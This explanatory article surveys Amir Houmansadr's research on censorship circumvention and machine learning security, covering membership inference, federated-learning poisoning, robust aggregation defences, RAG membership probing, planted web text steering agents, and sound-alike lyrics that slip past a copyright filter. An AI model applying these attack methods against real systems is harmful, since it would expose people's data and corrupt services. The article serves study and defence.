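# Amir Houmansadr's research on machine learning privacy and security, and what it implies for deployed AI

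## Who Amir Houmansadr is and how an attack on a machine learning system is described

Amir Houmansadr is a professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on the security and privacy of computer networks and machine learning systems. A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Outsiders may be able to exploit this by working out which examples went into the system, slipping in bad ones, or sending inputs that make it misbehave or run up its owner's computing bill. Houmansadr and his students study such attacks mainly by building them and measuring how well they work, and have also designed defences.

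Houmansadr received his doctorate from the University of Illinois in 2012, spent two years at the University of Texas at Austin and joined UMass Amherst in 2014, where he became a full professor in September 2025. His early papers are about getting around internet censorship and about traffic analysis, which means inferring what people do online from the size and timing of their encrypted data. He still works on both. He leads the Secure, Private Internet (SPIN) group and, with Eugene Bagdasarian, the UMass AI Security Lab, whose topics include membership inference (working out whether a given record was in a model's training data) and the security of autonomous agents. Of the eleven doctoral students SPIN lists, six work on AI and five on networks and censorship. In 2026 two of the students, Ali Zohaib and Jade Sheffey, presented CircumVolve, the subject of UMass Amherst's *Researchers Use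 AI to Outsmart Nation-State Internet Censorship* (2026).

The attacker in this research is mostly a person or an organisation, such as a fraudster, a competitor or a government. Research on AI systems that pursue aims of their own is a different field, and UMass Amherst keeps the two somewhat separate. Bagdasarian's staff page there lists both the AI Security Lab and a separate AI Safety Initiative, co-led with Shlomo Zilberstein. The two fields overlap, however. The Five Colleges description of *Computer Science 692PA*, a seminar that Houmansadr co-taught in autumn 2025, mentions models that are "mis-designed or exploited by adversaries", though his own papers are mostly about exploitation.

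In interviews Houmansadr talks mainly about internet freedom. He mentions his own experience of censorship in UMass Amherst's *Houmansadr Receives $580,000 Grant to Fight Internet Censorship*, and in the university's *How Games Might be the Key to Avoiding Digital Censorship* he describes the contest with censors as a game in which every move has drawbacks as well as benefits. There is less material on his views about AI. In May 2023 he gave the opening keynote at BANDS, a workshop on backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model) at the machine learning conference ICLR, but ICLR's listing, *Keynote Talk by Amir Houmansadr* (2023), gives neither a title nor an abstract for the talk. An undated set of his slides on federated learning is more informative. The other sources for his views on AI are his papers, which are joint work, mostly with a student as lead author.

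### A censorship study from 2013

One of Houmansadr's network papers, *The Parrot is Dead* (2013, with Brubaker and Shmatikov), shows how he tests a security claim. Tor is a network of relays that hides who is communicating with whom, and several governments block it. Around 2012 researchers designed tools that disguise forbidden traffic as something a censor would hesitate to block, such as a Skype call. The paper examines three of these tools: SkypeMorph, StegoTorus and CensorSpoofer.

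They began by describing different kinds of censor. A passive censor only watches traffic. An active one also delays, drops or alters data in open connections, and a proactive one sends its own probes to suspicious addresses. Censors also differ in how much they can see and store. The weakest in the paper controls perhaps one Wi-Fi access point. A stronger one is a state that sees everything but has to decide immediately, because it cannot keep or process long records. The strongest is a state that can record a country's traffic and take its time analysing it.

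Then they ran the tools and looked for things that the genuine programs do and the imitations do not. A real Skype call sends sound and pictures over one connection and keeps a second one open for control messages. SkypeMorph and StegoTorus reproduced the packet sizes of a Skype video call, but neither opened the control connection, so the owner of a single router could tell them from Skype. StegoTorus could also pose as a web server. The researchers sent it nine kinds of request, and when they asked for a page that did not exist, it replied "200 OK", where a real server replies "404 Not Found". CensorSpoofer's weakness was worse because no repair could remove it. The tool puts a bystander's address on its packets, so that the bystander seems to be the other party to an internet phone call. A censor can check this by calling that address, because genuine phone software sends some reply and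 the bystander's address sent none.

Houmansadr and colleagues also considered improved versions of the two Skype imitators, with a fake control connection added, but these would still have been detectable. When they dropped a few packets from a genuine Skype call, a burst of traffic followed on the control connection, which a fake connection carrying dummy data would not produce. They attributed the failures to designers preparing for a state that ran heavy statistics on a whole country's traffic and neglecting much weaker censors. They judged a partial disguise worse than none, because its users stood out more than users of plain Tor did. They advised running the real program and hiding the data inside it. In *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a message to the Tor project's mailing list, Kadianakis (2013) reported having started to think about a similar approach, with a real browser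 at one end and a real web server at the other.

### From training data to daily use

To see where outsiders come into contact with a machine learning system, suppose a bank builds an assistant to answer customers' questions. The bank first collects text from public websites and old conversations with customers, so anyone who can publish a web page or write to the bank can put text into the collection. Putting text there to corrupt the model is called data poisoning.

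Next the bank trains the model. Training gradually adjusts the model's many internal values, called parameters, to reduce its errors on the examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the error rises or falls as each parameter changes, which shows the direction to move it. Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. If *w* is 2 and a training example has input 3 and correct answer 9, the model outputs 6, and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient of (3*w* − 9)² is 6(3*w* − 9), or −18 here, so increasing *w* slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, *w* moves from 2 to 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. In a large model, each step adjusts billions of parameters at once.

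Gradients depend on the example, so a person who sees them may learn something about it. An attacker can also use gradients to make a model worse by stepping uphill instead of downhill. Houmansadr presents such an uphill attack in *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, the slides mentioned earlier.

Federated learning is meant for cases where the data cannot leave the place where people produced it. Several banks may want a joint model without showing each other their customer data, or a company may want to learn from what people type on their phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Virat Shejwalkar was Houmansadr's doctoral student, and the other two co-authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, were at Google. In each round, the server picks *n* of the *N* participants, called clients, and sends them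 the current model θ. Client *k* trains it further on its own data, which gives slightly different parameters θₖ, and returns only the difference, θₖ − θ. The server combines the differences using an aggregation rule, the simplest being an average, then scales the result by a step size and adds it to θ. Google's Gboard keyboard learns to predict the next word this way.

Federated learning leaves the raw data with the clients, but it lets strangers take part in training. Each client that the server picks receives a working copy of the model and sends back an update to the shared model. The server cannot see the data behind that update. A client can mislabel its data, or it can skip the data and write a harmful update directly, which is called model poisoning.

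Once training ends, the bank decides how to release the assistant, which determines how much an outsider can see. If it publishes the parameters, everyone has white-box access and can compute gradients. If it keeps the model on its own servers, customers have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs, which in some systems include a probability for each possible answer. If they see only the final answer, the access is label-only. Houmansadr's slides also include what he calls "nobox" access, where the attacker cannot see the model at all.

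The model also takes in outside text during daily use. The bank's interest rates change every week, and retraining the model each time would be slow and expensive, so the bank uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a customer asks a question, a search program fetches a few relevant passages from a document store or the web and gives them to the model with the question. The model uses the passages to write its answer. If the store is private, a customer who asks enough well-chosen questions may find out what is in it. Someone who gets a document into the store, or owns a web page that the search finds, can influence the answers. They can also include material that makes the model produce far more text than the question needs, which slows the service and costs the bank money.

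In an agent, the model's output instructs other software to, for example, open a page, run a program or send a message. The result returns to the model as new input, and this repeats until the task is complete. A sentence planted on a web page can therefore lead to a payment or a deleted file, whereas in an ordinary chatbot it leads at worst to a bad answer. In 2025 Houmansadr taught a seminar on privacy and security problems of this sort, UMass Amherst's *COMPSCI 692 PA Seminar*, with Bagdasarian and Brian Levine. The announcement said the seminar would connect these problems to "fundamental issues from previous decades". One obvious candidate is the confusion of data with instructions, which has long troubled computer security.

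### The parts of a threat model

So the bank's assistant can go wrong in many places, but few attackers can reach all of them. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can control, and what resources the attacker has. Without one, the bank learns very little from the claim that an attack "works".

Attackers have different goals. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants to get something past a system that otherwise runs normally from one who wants to ruin the service for its legitimate users. With a spam filter, the first attacker is a spammer, and the second might be a rival company that wants the filter's customers to leave. Attackers may care about a few particular inputs or all inputs, and they may need one specific wrong answer or accept any wrong answer.

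An attacker's knowledge, access and control tend to go together, and many threat models are unrealistic because they ignore this. One of Houmansadr's slides includes the remark "Not all combinations are practical!" In federated learning on phones, an attacker who breaks into a phone's software can see the model, write the phone's updates and adjust them each round, but breaking into each phone takes skill and money. An attacker who only feeds bad data to phones doesn't have to break in and can reach many more of them, but can't see the model and poisons the data only once, in advance. Shejwalkar and colleagues examined the possible combinations for attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy and considered only these two practical.

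Whether an attack is feasible can depend on the share of the system the attacker controls. The strongest attacks in the literature before 2021 assumed that the attacker held up to 25% of the clients. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, that means 250, which sounds feasible. Gboard had about a billion installations, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that 25% of those would be 250 million phones. Nobody can carry out the attack at that scale, even though its goal and mathematics are unchanged.

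They took 0.1% of clients as a practical share for an attacker who only supplies bad data. On a handwriting recognition task with plain averaging, such an attacker lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. They allowed only 0.01% for an attacker who writes the updates directly, and that attacker lowered accuracy to 73.4%. I would not call a ten-point drop harmless, but controlling even 0.01% of a billion phones would mean breaking into 100,000 of them. The experiment simulated 34,000 clients, so applying its results to a billion phones is an extrapolation.

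The designers in the 2013 censorship study had underestimated the threat. They had prepared for an attacker with large resources, but one with few could beat them. Researchers in the federated learning literature made the opposite mistake, preparing for an attacker who would need so many resources that none was likely to exist. Both errors came to light when somebody asked what a real opponent could see and do.

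An attacker may also know which defence is in place, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. If the server discards any update that lies far from the others, it will catch a crude attacker who sends an enormous harmful update. An adaptive attacker estimates how widely honest updates vary and sends the most harmful update that still falls within that range. Shejwalkar and colleagues did something similar with mislabelled data. Adding more mislabelled examples made an update more damaging but also easier to spot, so they tuned the number of examples to the aggregation rule they were attacking. A defence tested only against crude attacks may therefore seem stronger than it is.

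Whether a real attacker would know the defence varies from system to system. In 2021, an attacker could have guessed it for federated learning because, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only rule that applications used in practice.

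## Finding out what data a model has seen

The least an attacker can learn about a model's training data is whether it included a particular record. The attacker must already have the record, but learning that it was used can still reveal something new about the person. Suppose a bank trains a model only on customers who have fallen behind on their loans. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data then knows that the neighbour has fallen behind on a loan. Similarly, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with one illness, showing that someone's record was used reveals that they have had that illness.

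Researchers describe membership inference as a game. In the version used in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record, its correct label and access to the model, and has to say whether the record came from the training set, which a random guess gets right half the time.

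The attack is easier if the model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, on the training examples in particular, so a low loss suggests that a record is a member. A cruder rule is to answer "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. If a model is right on 99% of its training records and 44% of new ones, this rule correctly identifies 99% of members and 56% of non-members, for an average accuracy of 77.5% across the two groups. If the model did equally well on both, the rule would be no better than random guessing.

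### What gradients give away

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr examined what an attacker gains from white-box access. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019.

A neural network computes in layers, each passing its results to the next. A white-box attacker can see every layer's results, but this extra access was almost useless. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, the attack was 74.6% accurate using either the final output alone or the last three layers combined. Early layers pick out simple features that most pictures share, and the last layers reveal only about as much as the final output.

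Gradients helped more, because training pushes the gradient towards zero on the records it uses. In the earlier one-parameter example, training on input 3 and answer 9 ends with *w* at 3, where the gradient is zero. A record with input 3 and answer 10, which the model never trained on, still has a gradient of 6(9 − 10) = −6. A large model has millions of parameters, so its gradient on a record is a list of millions of numbers. Those numbers can differ between members and non-members even when the model's answers look much the same.

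The attacker runs the target record through the model and notes each layer's output, the final answer and the loss, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's parameters. All this goes into a second neural network, the attack model, which processes each layer's data separately and then combines the results into the probability that the record was in the training data. The researchers trained the attack model on records whose membership in the training data they knew.

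They used three datasets. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes, Purchase100 has the shopping histories of 197,324 customers, and Texas100 has 67,330 hospital discharge records. The table gives the attack's accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score 50. The last two columns are for federated learning with four participants.

| Data and model | Model's accuracy on training / new data | Black-box | White-box, with gradients | Federated: active participant | Federated: active server |
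|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99 / 44 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100 / 82 | 67.7 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89 / 73 | 62.2 | 64.3 | – | – |
| Texas100 | 81.6 / 52 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 71.7 |
| Purchase100 | 100 / 80 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 69.8 | 82.5 |

The AlexNet result is less impressive than it looks, because the crude rule above would score 77.5% on that model without using gradients. DenseNet, the best CIFAR-100 model Nasr and colleagues tested, is more interesting because the attack scored 74.3% on it, while the crude rule would score only 59%. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the gradients, since the paper gives black-box accuracy on DenseNet as 54.5% in its introduction and 67.7% in its results table. ResNet had a similar gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data but leaked much less. Nasr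 and colleagues attributed this to size, as DenseNet had 25.6 million parameters and ResNet 1.7 million.

White-box access is realistic for a published model, but the attack model was trained on examples that included half of the target's training set, and few attackers would know that much. The researchers also built a version that doesn't require the attacker to know any members in advance. It sorts records into two groups and labels the group with smaller gradients as members. This version reached 71.2% on DenseNet, though the attacker still needs a collection of records that partly overlaps with the training set.

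In federated learning, the attacker can also interfere with training. Suppose a participant wants to know whether record *x* is in someone else's data. The participant computes the gradient of the loss on *x*, changes the model's parameters to increase that loss, and sends the result to the server as an ordinary update. If another participant has *x*, their training soon brings the loss back down; otherwise it stays high. The attacker repeats this every round. On DenseNet, this raised a participant's accuracy at inferring whether a record was in the others' data from 72.2% to 76.7%.

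The server can do more because it sees each participant's update separately. It reached 79.2% accuracy on DenseNet just by observing these updates. It reached 87.3% when it also raised the loss and withheld the other participants' updates from one participant, which made that participant's copy of the model retain more of the participant's own data.

These attacks are plausible when a few banks or hospitals train a model together, especially if one of them runs the server, but much less plausible for one phone among millions. An attack by a participant who only watched was 89.0% accurate with two participants in total and 67.2% with five, because averaging blurs each participant's contribution.

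### Three defences and a guarantee

Houmansadr and his colleagues have also proposed ways to train models that leak less. In adversarial regularization, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr published in 2018, the developer trains the model against a simulated attacker. If *f* is the model and *h* the attacker, training looks for

min over *f* of [ *L*(*f*) + λ · max over *h* of *G*(*h*, *f*) ]

*L* is the model's loss on its training data, and *G* measures how well the attacker *h* distinguishes the training records from a reference set of non-members. The inner maximum finds the best attacker against the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to be both accurate and hard to attack. A larger λ increases privacy but reduces accuracy.

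In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence based on knowledge transfer, in which the released model is never trained directly on the private data. The developer trains a first model on the private data, uses it to label public records, trains a second model on those labelled records, and releases only the second model. This requires suitable public data, and the second model can learn only what the first model's labels convey.

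SELENA (2022), by Tang, Mahloujifar, Houmansadr and colleagues, does not need public data. The developer trains several models on different parts of the private data, so that for every record there are some models that never saw it. Those models label the record, and a final model trains on the labels. The final model's answers on records in the private data therefore resemble its answers on unfamiliar records. SELENA requires extra computing because the developer has to train all the intermediate models.

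Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Diffence*, compared several defences on three datasets of small images. Without a defence, their best attack was 77.7% accurate on average. Adversarial regularization reduced attack accuracy to 58.9% and lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. SELENA reduced attack accuracy to 60.9% and lowered the model's accuracy by 2.1 points. The comparison did not include knowledge transfer.

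Their comparison also included differential privacy, which cost the most accuracy, 9.1 points, and brought the attack down to 56.2%. It is a different sort of defence because it comes with a proof. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

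where ε and δ are numbers that the developer chooses and δ is tiny. In other words, adding or removing one person can barely change the chance of any outcome, provided that ε is small. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each record's gradient during training and adds random noise.

This means that, ignoring δ, no attack's true positive rate can exceed e^ε times its false positive rate. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members can identify at most 0.27% of members. This limit holds for every person in the data, however much the attacker knows, and it covers attacks not yet invented. The other three defences have no such guarantee and are only known to resist attacks that someone has tried on them.

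The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, which many papers treat as moderate, e^ε is about 2,981, and the limit at a 0.1% false positive rate is practically meaningless. Privacy losses also add up when a developer trains several models on the same data. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in ordinary models without differential privacy. Combining the outputs of several models that shared one set of face photographs gave 86.9% accuracy, well above the best attack on any single model.

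### Why average accuracy misleads

Nearly all the figures so far are average accuracies. Carlini and colleagues, who included Nasr, argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagined one attack that is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously harms a few people while the second is useless.

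Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. An attack with a 5% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 500 members and 10 non-members, so 98% of its flags are correct. Its accuracy is only about 52% because it misses 9,500 members. An attack with rates of 60% and 40% flags 6,000 members and 4,000 non-members. Its accuracy is higher, at 60%, but only 60% of its flags are correct, so the attacker cannot be sure about anyone.

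Carlini and colleagues found this problem in a real attack. The rule that a low loss means "member" was 60% accurate on a well-trained image model. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. They proposed a better attack, LiRA. The attacker trains many copies of the model, some with the target record and some without, then checks which group's losses on that record are closer to the real model's. At low false positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. Training the copies takes a lot of compute, but Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, later got strong results with only one or two.

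The 98% precision assumes that half the tested records are members. If the same attacker tested a million non-members alongside the 10,000 members, they would correctly identify 500 members but wrongly flag 1,000 non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that when members were rarer and the models were trained to avoid overfitting, LiRA's precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels, and repeated runs often disagreed on which records were most exposed.

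Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) also got different results when they retested five defences, including SELENA, under a stricter test in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They argued that even the true positive rate over a whole dataset could hide harm to individuals. Their example was a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. This defence scores better as more records are added to the test, even though it gives that person no privacy.

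So they planted records that resemble the most exposed ones in a dataset, adapted LiRA to each defence and measured the leakage on the planted records only. They found about ten times as much leakage as the earlier evaluations had suggested. None of the five defences did as well as DP-SGD with the noise set low enough to keep the model accurate, even though its formal guarantee is worthless at that setting. Earlier papers had compared their defences with versions of DP-SGD that were much less accurate than they needed to be. The nine-point loss of accuracy in the *Diffence* comparison may therefore be due as much to the settings as to the method.

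### An attack with one query and a defence that changes the input

An obvious precaution is to hide the model's probabilities and return only the final label. Attackers could get around this, but the best attacks needed about 6,000 queries per record, which is slow and easy to notice. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh, Maji and Houmansadr, NeurIPS 2024) reduced that to one query per record.

OSLO uses small, carefully chosen changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. The change has to be larger if the classifier was trained on that picture. The attacker first trains several substitute models on similar data and uses the gradients of some of them to work out how to alter the picture. The attacker stops altering it once the other models' confidence in the correct label falls below a threshold. By then the change should be just enough to fool a model that wasn't trained on the picture. The attacker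 then sends the altered picture to the real model. If the model still labels it correctly, the original was probably in its training set.

On CIFAR-100, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, OSLO identified 6.7% of members, while the best earlier label-only attack identified 0.3%. The test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so OSLO correctly identified 67 members and wrongly flagged one non-member, and one more mistake would have doubled the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, where a single mistake matters less, the figures were 18.9% and 2.7%. The check models were essential, since when the researchers changed every picture by the same amount instead, one setting identified 20.1% of members but also wrongly flagged 13% of non-members.

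OSLO needs very little access to the target, and one query will not attract attention. But the attacker also needs data to train substitute models, which in this case were trained on 25,000 pictures from the same source as the target's training set. Such data is much harder to get when the target was trained on a hospital's scans than when it was trained on an easily obtained public benchmark.

*Diffence*, published at the NDSS conference in 2025, is a defence that changes the model's input but not the model itself. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. When a user submits a picture, the system adds some noise and has the diffusion model remove it, which produces a slightly different picture of the same thing. It does this 30 times, discards any version that the classifier labels differently from the original, and returns the classifier's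 output for one of the remaining versions. Since the classifier never trained on that version, its confidence should reveal less about whether it trained on the original.

This reduced the best attack's average accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4% on undefended models, and from 60.9% to 55.2% on models defended with SELENA. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same because the label never changes, but each query took 57 milliseconds longer. The attackers in the tests knew about the defence and could practise on pictures cleaned up in the same way. However, Peng and colleagues measured the true positive rate at a low false positive rate on only one dataset, and, unlike Aerni and colleagues, they did not single out the most exposed records.

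Diffence leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it does nothing to stop label-only attacks such as OSLO. Diffence's designers acknowledged this weakness and suggested combining the method with a defence such as SELENA. The diffusion model must also stay hidden, because by default it trains on the same private pictures as the classifier. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) could infer membership from diffusion models with as few as two queries when it had direct access to them. No attack designed specifically against Diffence seems to have appeared since.

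### Document stores and language models

An attacker may want to know whether a RAG system's store contains a certain document. A filter could easily catch a direct question. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which Houmansadr co-wrote, describes how to find out using ordinary-looking questions. The attacker, who has a copy of the document, has a language model write a short summary that contains the document's key terms and sounds like the start of a customer's question. This makes the search program likely to fetch the document if it is in the store. The attacker then adds questions that are hard to answer correctly without the document.

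Suppose a rival of the bank has obtained a draft memo on fees and wants to know whether the bank's assistant uses it. The rival might write "I have a question about the spring fee change for small businesses" and ask whether accounts opened before March are exempt. If the assistant gets several such details right, the memo is probably in its document store. The rival needs only the access a customer has. But the method can give a false positive if the same details are in another document, or if the model learned them in training.

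It is much harder to tell whether a text was in a language model's pretraining data, the huge collection it first learns from. The model reads a document from a RAG store just before it answers, but it may see a pretraining text only once among billions of others. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that membership itself is blurred, since a text that was never in the collection may largely repeat one that was.

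Several attacks meant to detect whether a language model was trained on a given text once seemed to work well. According to Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, many of those results came from a flaw in the tests. The texts the model had trained on were older than the ones it hadn't, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's age. When both sets came from the same period, accuracy often fell close to chance.

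*CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts that the Pythia language models had seen late in training with texts scheduled for just afterwards. The researchers first confirmed that a classifier without access to the model could not tell the two groups apart. They then ran the known attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored each attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text the model has seen above a random one it has not. No attack did significantly better than 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

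Hayes, Shumailov, Cooper and their colleagues had slightly more success in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They ran LiRA on models of up to a billion parameters, which meant training many copies on billions of words. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider would have to spend a lot on computing to get a fairly weak signal. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

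Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is riskier. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the attacker compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the original give to each word of a text, concentrating on words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. This takes one pass through each model. Ranjan and colleagues also had good results on fine-tuned models with an uphill step much like the one from 2019. However, some of their non-members were false statements, so their attack may partly have been telling true statements from false ones. The old customer conversations that the bank uses for fine-tuning are probably more exposed than the web pages in the original model's pretraining data.

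A model sometimes reveals its training data by reproducing it. In *Bob's Confetti* (2025), Houmansadr and colleagues replaced the lyrics of well-known songs with different words that sound alike. When given these altered lyrics, music and video generators produced recognisable versions of the originals. A filter that only compares the wording of a request with the original lyrics could easily miss the altered ones.

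## Corrupting a model during training

An attacker who can contribute to a model's training may want to damage the model rather than learn what is in its data. Houmansadr and his students have studied this mainly in federated learning. In early 2021 they showed that untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to do worse on everything, could beat the best defences of the time. Later that year they argued that hardly anyone could carry out such attacks on a large real system.

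### How the server combines updates

In each round of federated learning, *n* clients return updates to the server. Client *k*'s update, ∇ₖ, is a list with one number for each parameter. With an aggregation rule *f* and a step size η, the server replaces the current parameters θ with

θ_new = θ + η · *f*(∇₁, …, ∇ₙ)

Suppose the model has a single parameter. Four honest clients send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.05. A malicious fifth client sends −100, which brings the plain average to −19.16 and moves the parameter far in the wrong direction. Nothing limits the size of an update, so one client can produce any average it likes.

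Robust aggregation rules limit this influence. One rule takes the median of the five numbers, which is 1.0. Another, the trimmed mean, drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.97. Both rules treat each parameter separately, whereas Multi-Krum compares whole updates, keeps those closest to their neighbours and averages them. It would discard the −100.

Norm bounding keeps every update but shrinks any whose norm exceeds a threshold τ. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server multiplies each update that is too long by τ/‖∇‖. With τ = 1.5, the −100 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.54. The parameter now moves about half as far as it should, but in the right direction.

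An adaptive attacker stays within the range of honest updates, which is wide because small differences across millions of parameters add up to a large distance. Much of the variation among honest updates cancels out in the average. A malicious update can be just as far from the average but have every parameter shifted in a harmful direction, and if all the malicious clients send the same update, their shifts don't cancel out.

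### The largest update that passes

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned this idea into a general method, which they presented at the NDSS conference in 2021. ("Byzantine" is the computer science term for participants that may behave in any way at all.) The attacker first estimates the honest average, ∇ᵇ. An attacker who cannot see other clients' updates can estimate it by training on the clean data of the devices under their control. The attacker then chooses a harmful direction ∇ᵖ, such as the reverse of the honest average, and builds the malicious update

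∇ᵐ = ∇ᵇ + γ∇ᵖ

The number γ sets how far the update goes in the harmful direction. To find the best value, the attacker simulates the server's rule. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker starts with a large γ and lowers it until the rule accepts the malicious updates, then adjusts it up and down in ever smaller steps to find the largest value that still passes. The median and the trimmed mean never reject a whole update, so against them the attacker looks for the γ that moves the result furthest from the average of the honest updates.

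Most rules limit the influence of outliers, so an attacker who does not know which rule is in use can still try to evade it by keeping the malicious update close to the honest ones. In one version, the malicious update's distance from any honest update cannot exceed the largest distance between two honest updates.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The last three columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The attackers had the same knowledge in the earlier attack, by Fang and colleagues, as in the new attack in the column next to it.

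| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Earlier attack | New attack, rule and honest updates known | New attack, neither known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 39.5 |

Keeping the rule secret would therefore have helped the server very little. The direction of the malicious update mattered more. Against Multi-Krum, reversing the honest average lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. The best direction, which moved each parameter according to how much honest clients disagreed about it, lowered accuracy by 36.8 points.

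Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, Divide-and-Conquer. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. If malicious clients all push the same way, hard enough to damage the model, this will roughly match the direction of their push. The server measures how far each update lies along it, discards the most extreme updates and averages the rest. Models can have millions of parameters, too many to analyse at once, so the server finds the direction using a random sample of 10,000, which the attacker cannot predict. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proved that the method can separate honest from malicious updates if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variation within each group and ε is the malicious share.

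On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack on Divide-and-Conquer was designed specifically against it and reduced accuracy by 6.1 points. The defence did much worse on handwriting, where each client's data came from a different person. Honest updates then point in so many directions that malicious ones are hard to detect. An attacker who knew the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. A real attacker would rarely have that knowledge, and the most damaging attack without it reduced accuracy by 12.7 points. To decide how many updates to discard, the server must also estimate how many clients are malicious.

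In another test in the paper, the server picked only 10 of the 50 clients in each round. The loss under the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 points to 14.0, because in many rounds the server picked few malicious clients.

### Attackers in a production system

*Back to the Drawing Board* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022) examines which of these attacks could happen in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues classified untargeted attackers by whether they write updates directly or only supply bad data, whether they can see the model, and whether they can adjust the attack during training or only prepare it once.

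They kept only two of the eight possible combinations, the attacker described earlier who breaks into devices and the one who only feeds them bad data. The other six are either impossible, such as writing updates without being able to see the model, or pointless, such as breaking into a device and then only supplying bad data.

They also compared the settings of earlier experiments with those they considered realistic for phones, drawing on surveys and discussions among specialists.

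| Setting | Earlier studies | Realistic for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of clients | 50 to 100 | Thousands to 10 billion |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious clients | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% supplying bad data, or 0.01% writing updates |

The limits on malicious clients are judgements about what is practical for an attacker. Buying a phone to take over costs about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's developer might reach far more phones, but could probably also take over the server, which no aggregation rule would prevent.

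Suppose a company has a million clients, 100 of them (0.01%) malicious, and picks 1,000 at random each round. On average, a round includes 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 malicious clients. The chance that a round includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so roughly nine rounds in ten have none. A laboratory test with 50 clients per round and 20% of them malicious, like the CIFAR-10 test above, has ten in every round.

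Norm bounding then limits the damage in the remaining rounds. A single malicious client among 1,000 can contribute at most τ/1,000 to the average. Ten among 50 can contribute up to τ/5, 200 times as much, and they do so every round.

The experiments supported this reasoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues built a stronger attack, which trains the model to make more errors and then scales the update to pass the server's rule. When the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and a realistic share of clients was malicious, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of three datasets. In most settings, this was still true with 1% of clients malicious. In a 5,000-round test with 0.1% of clients crafting malicious updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

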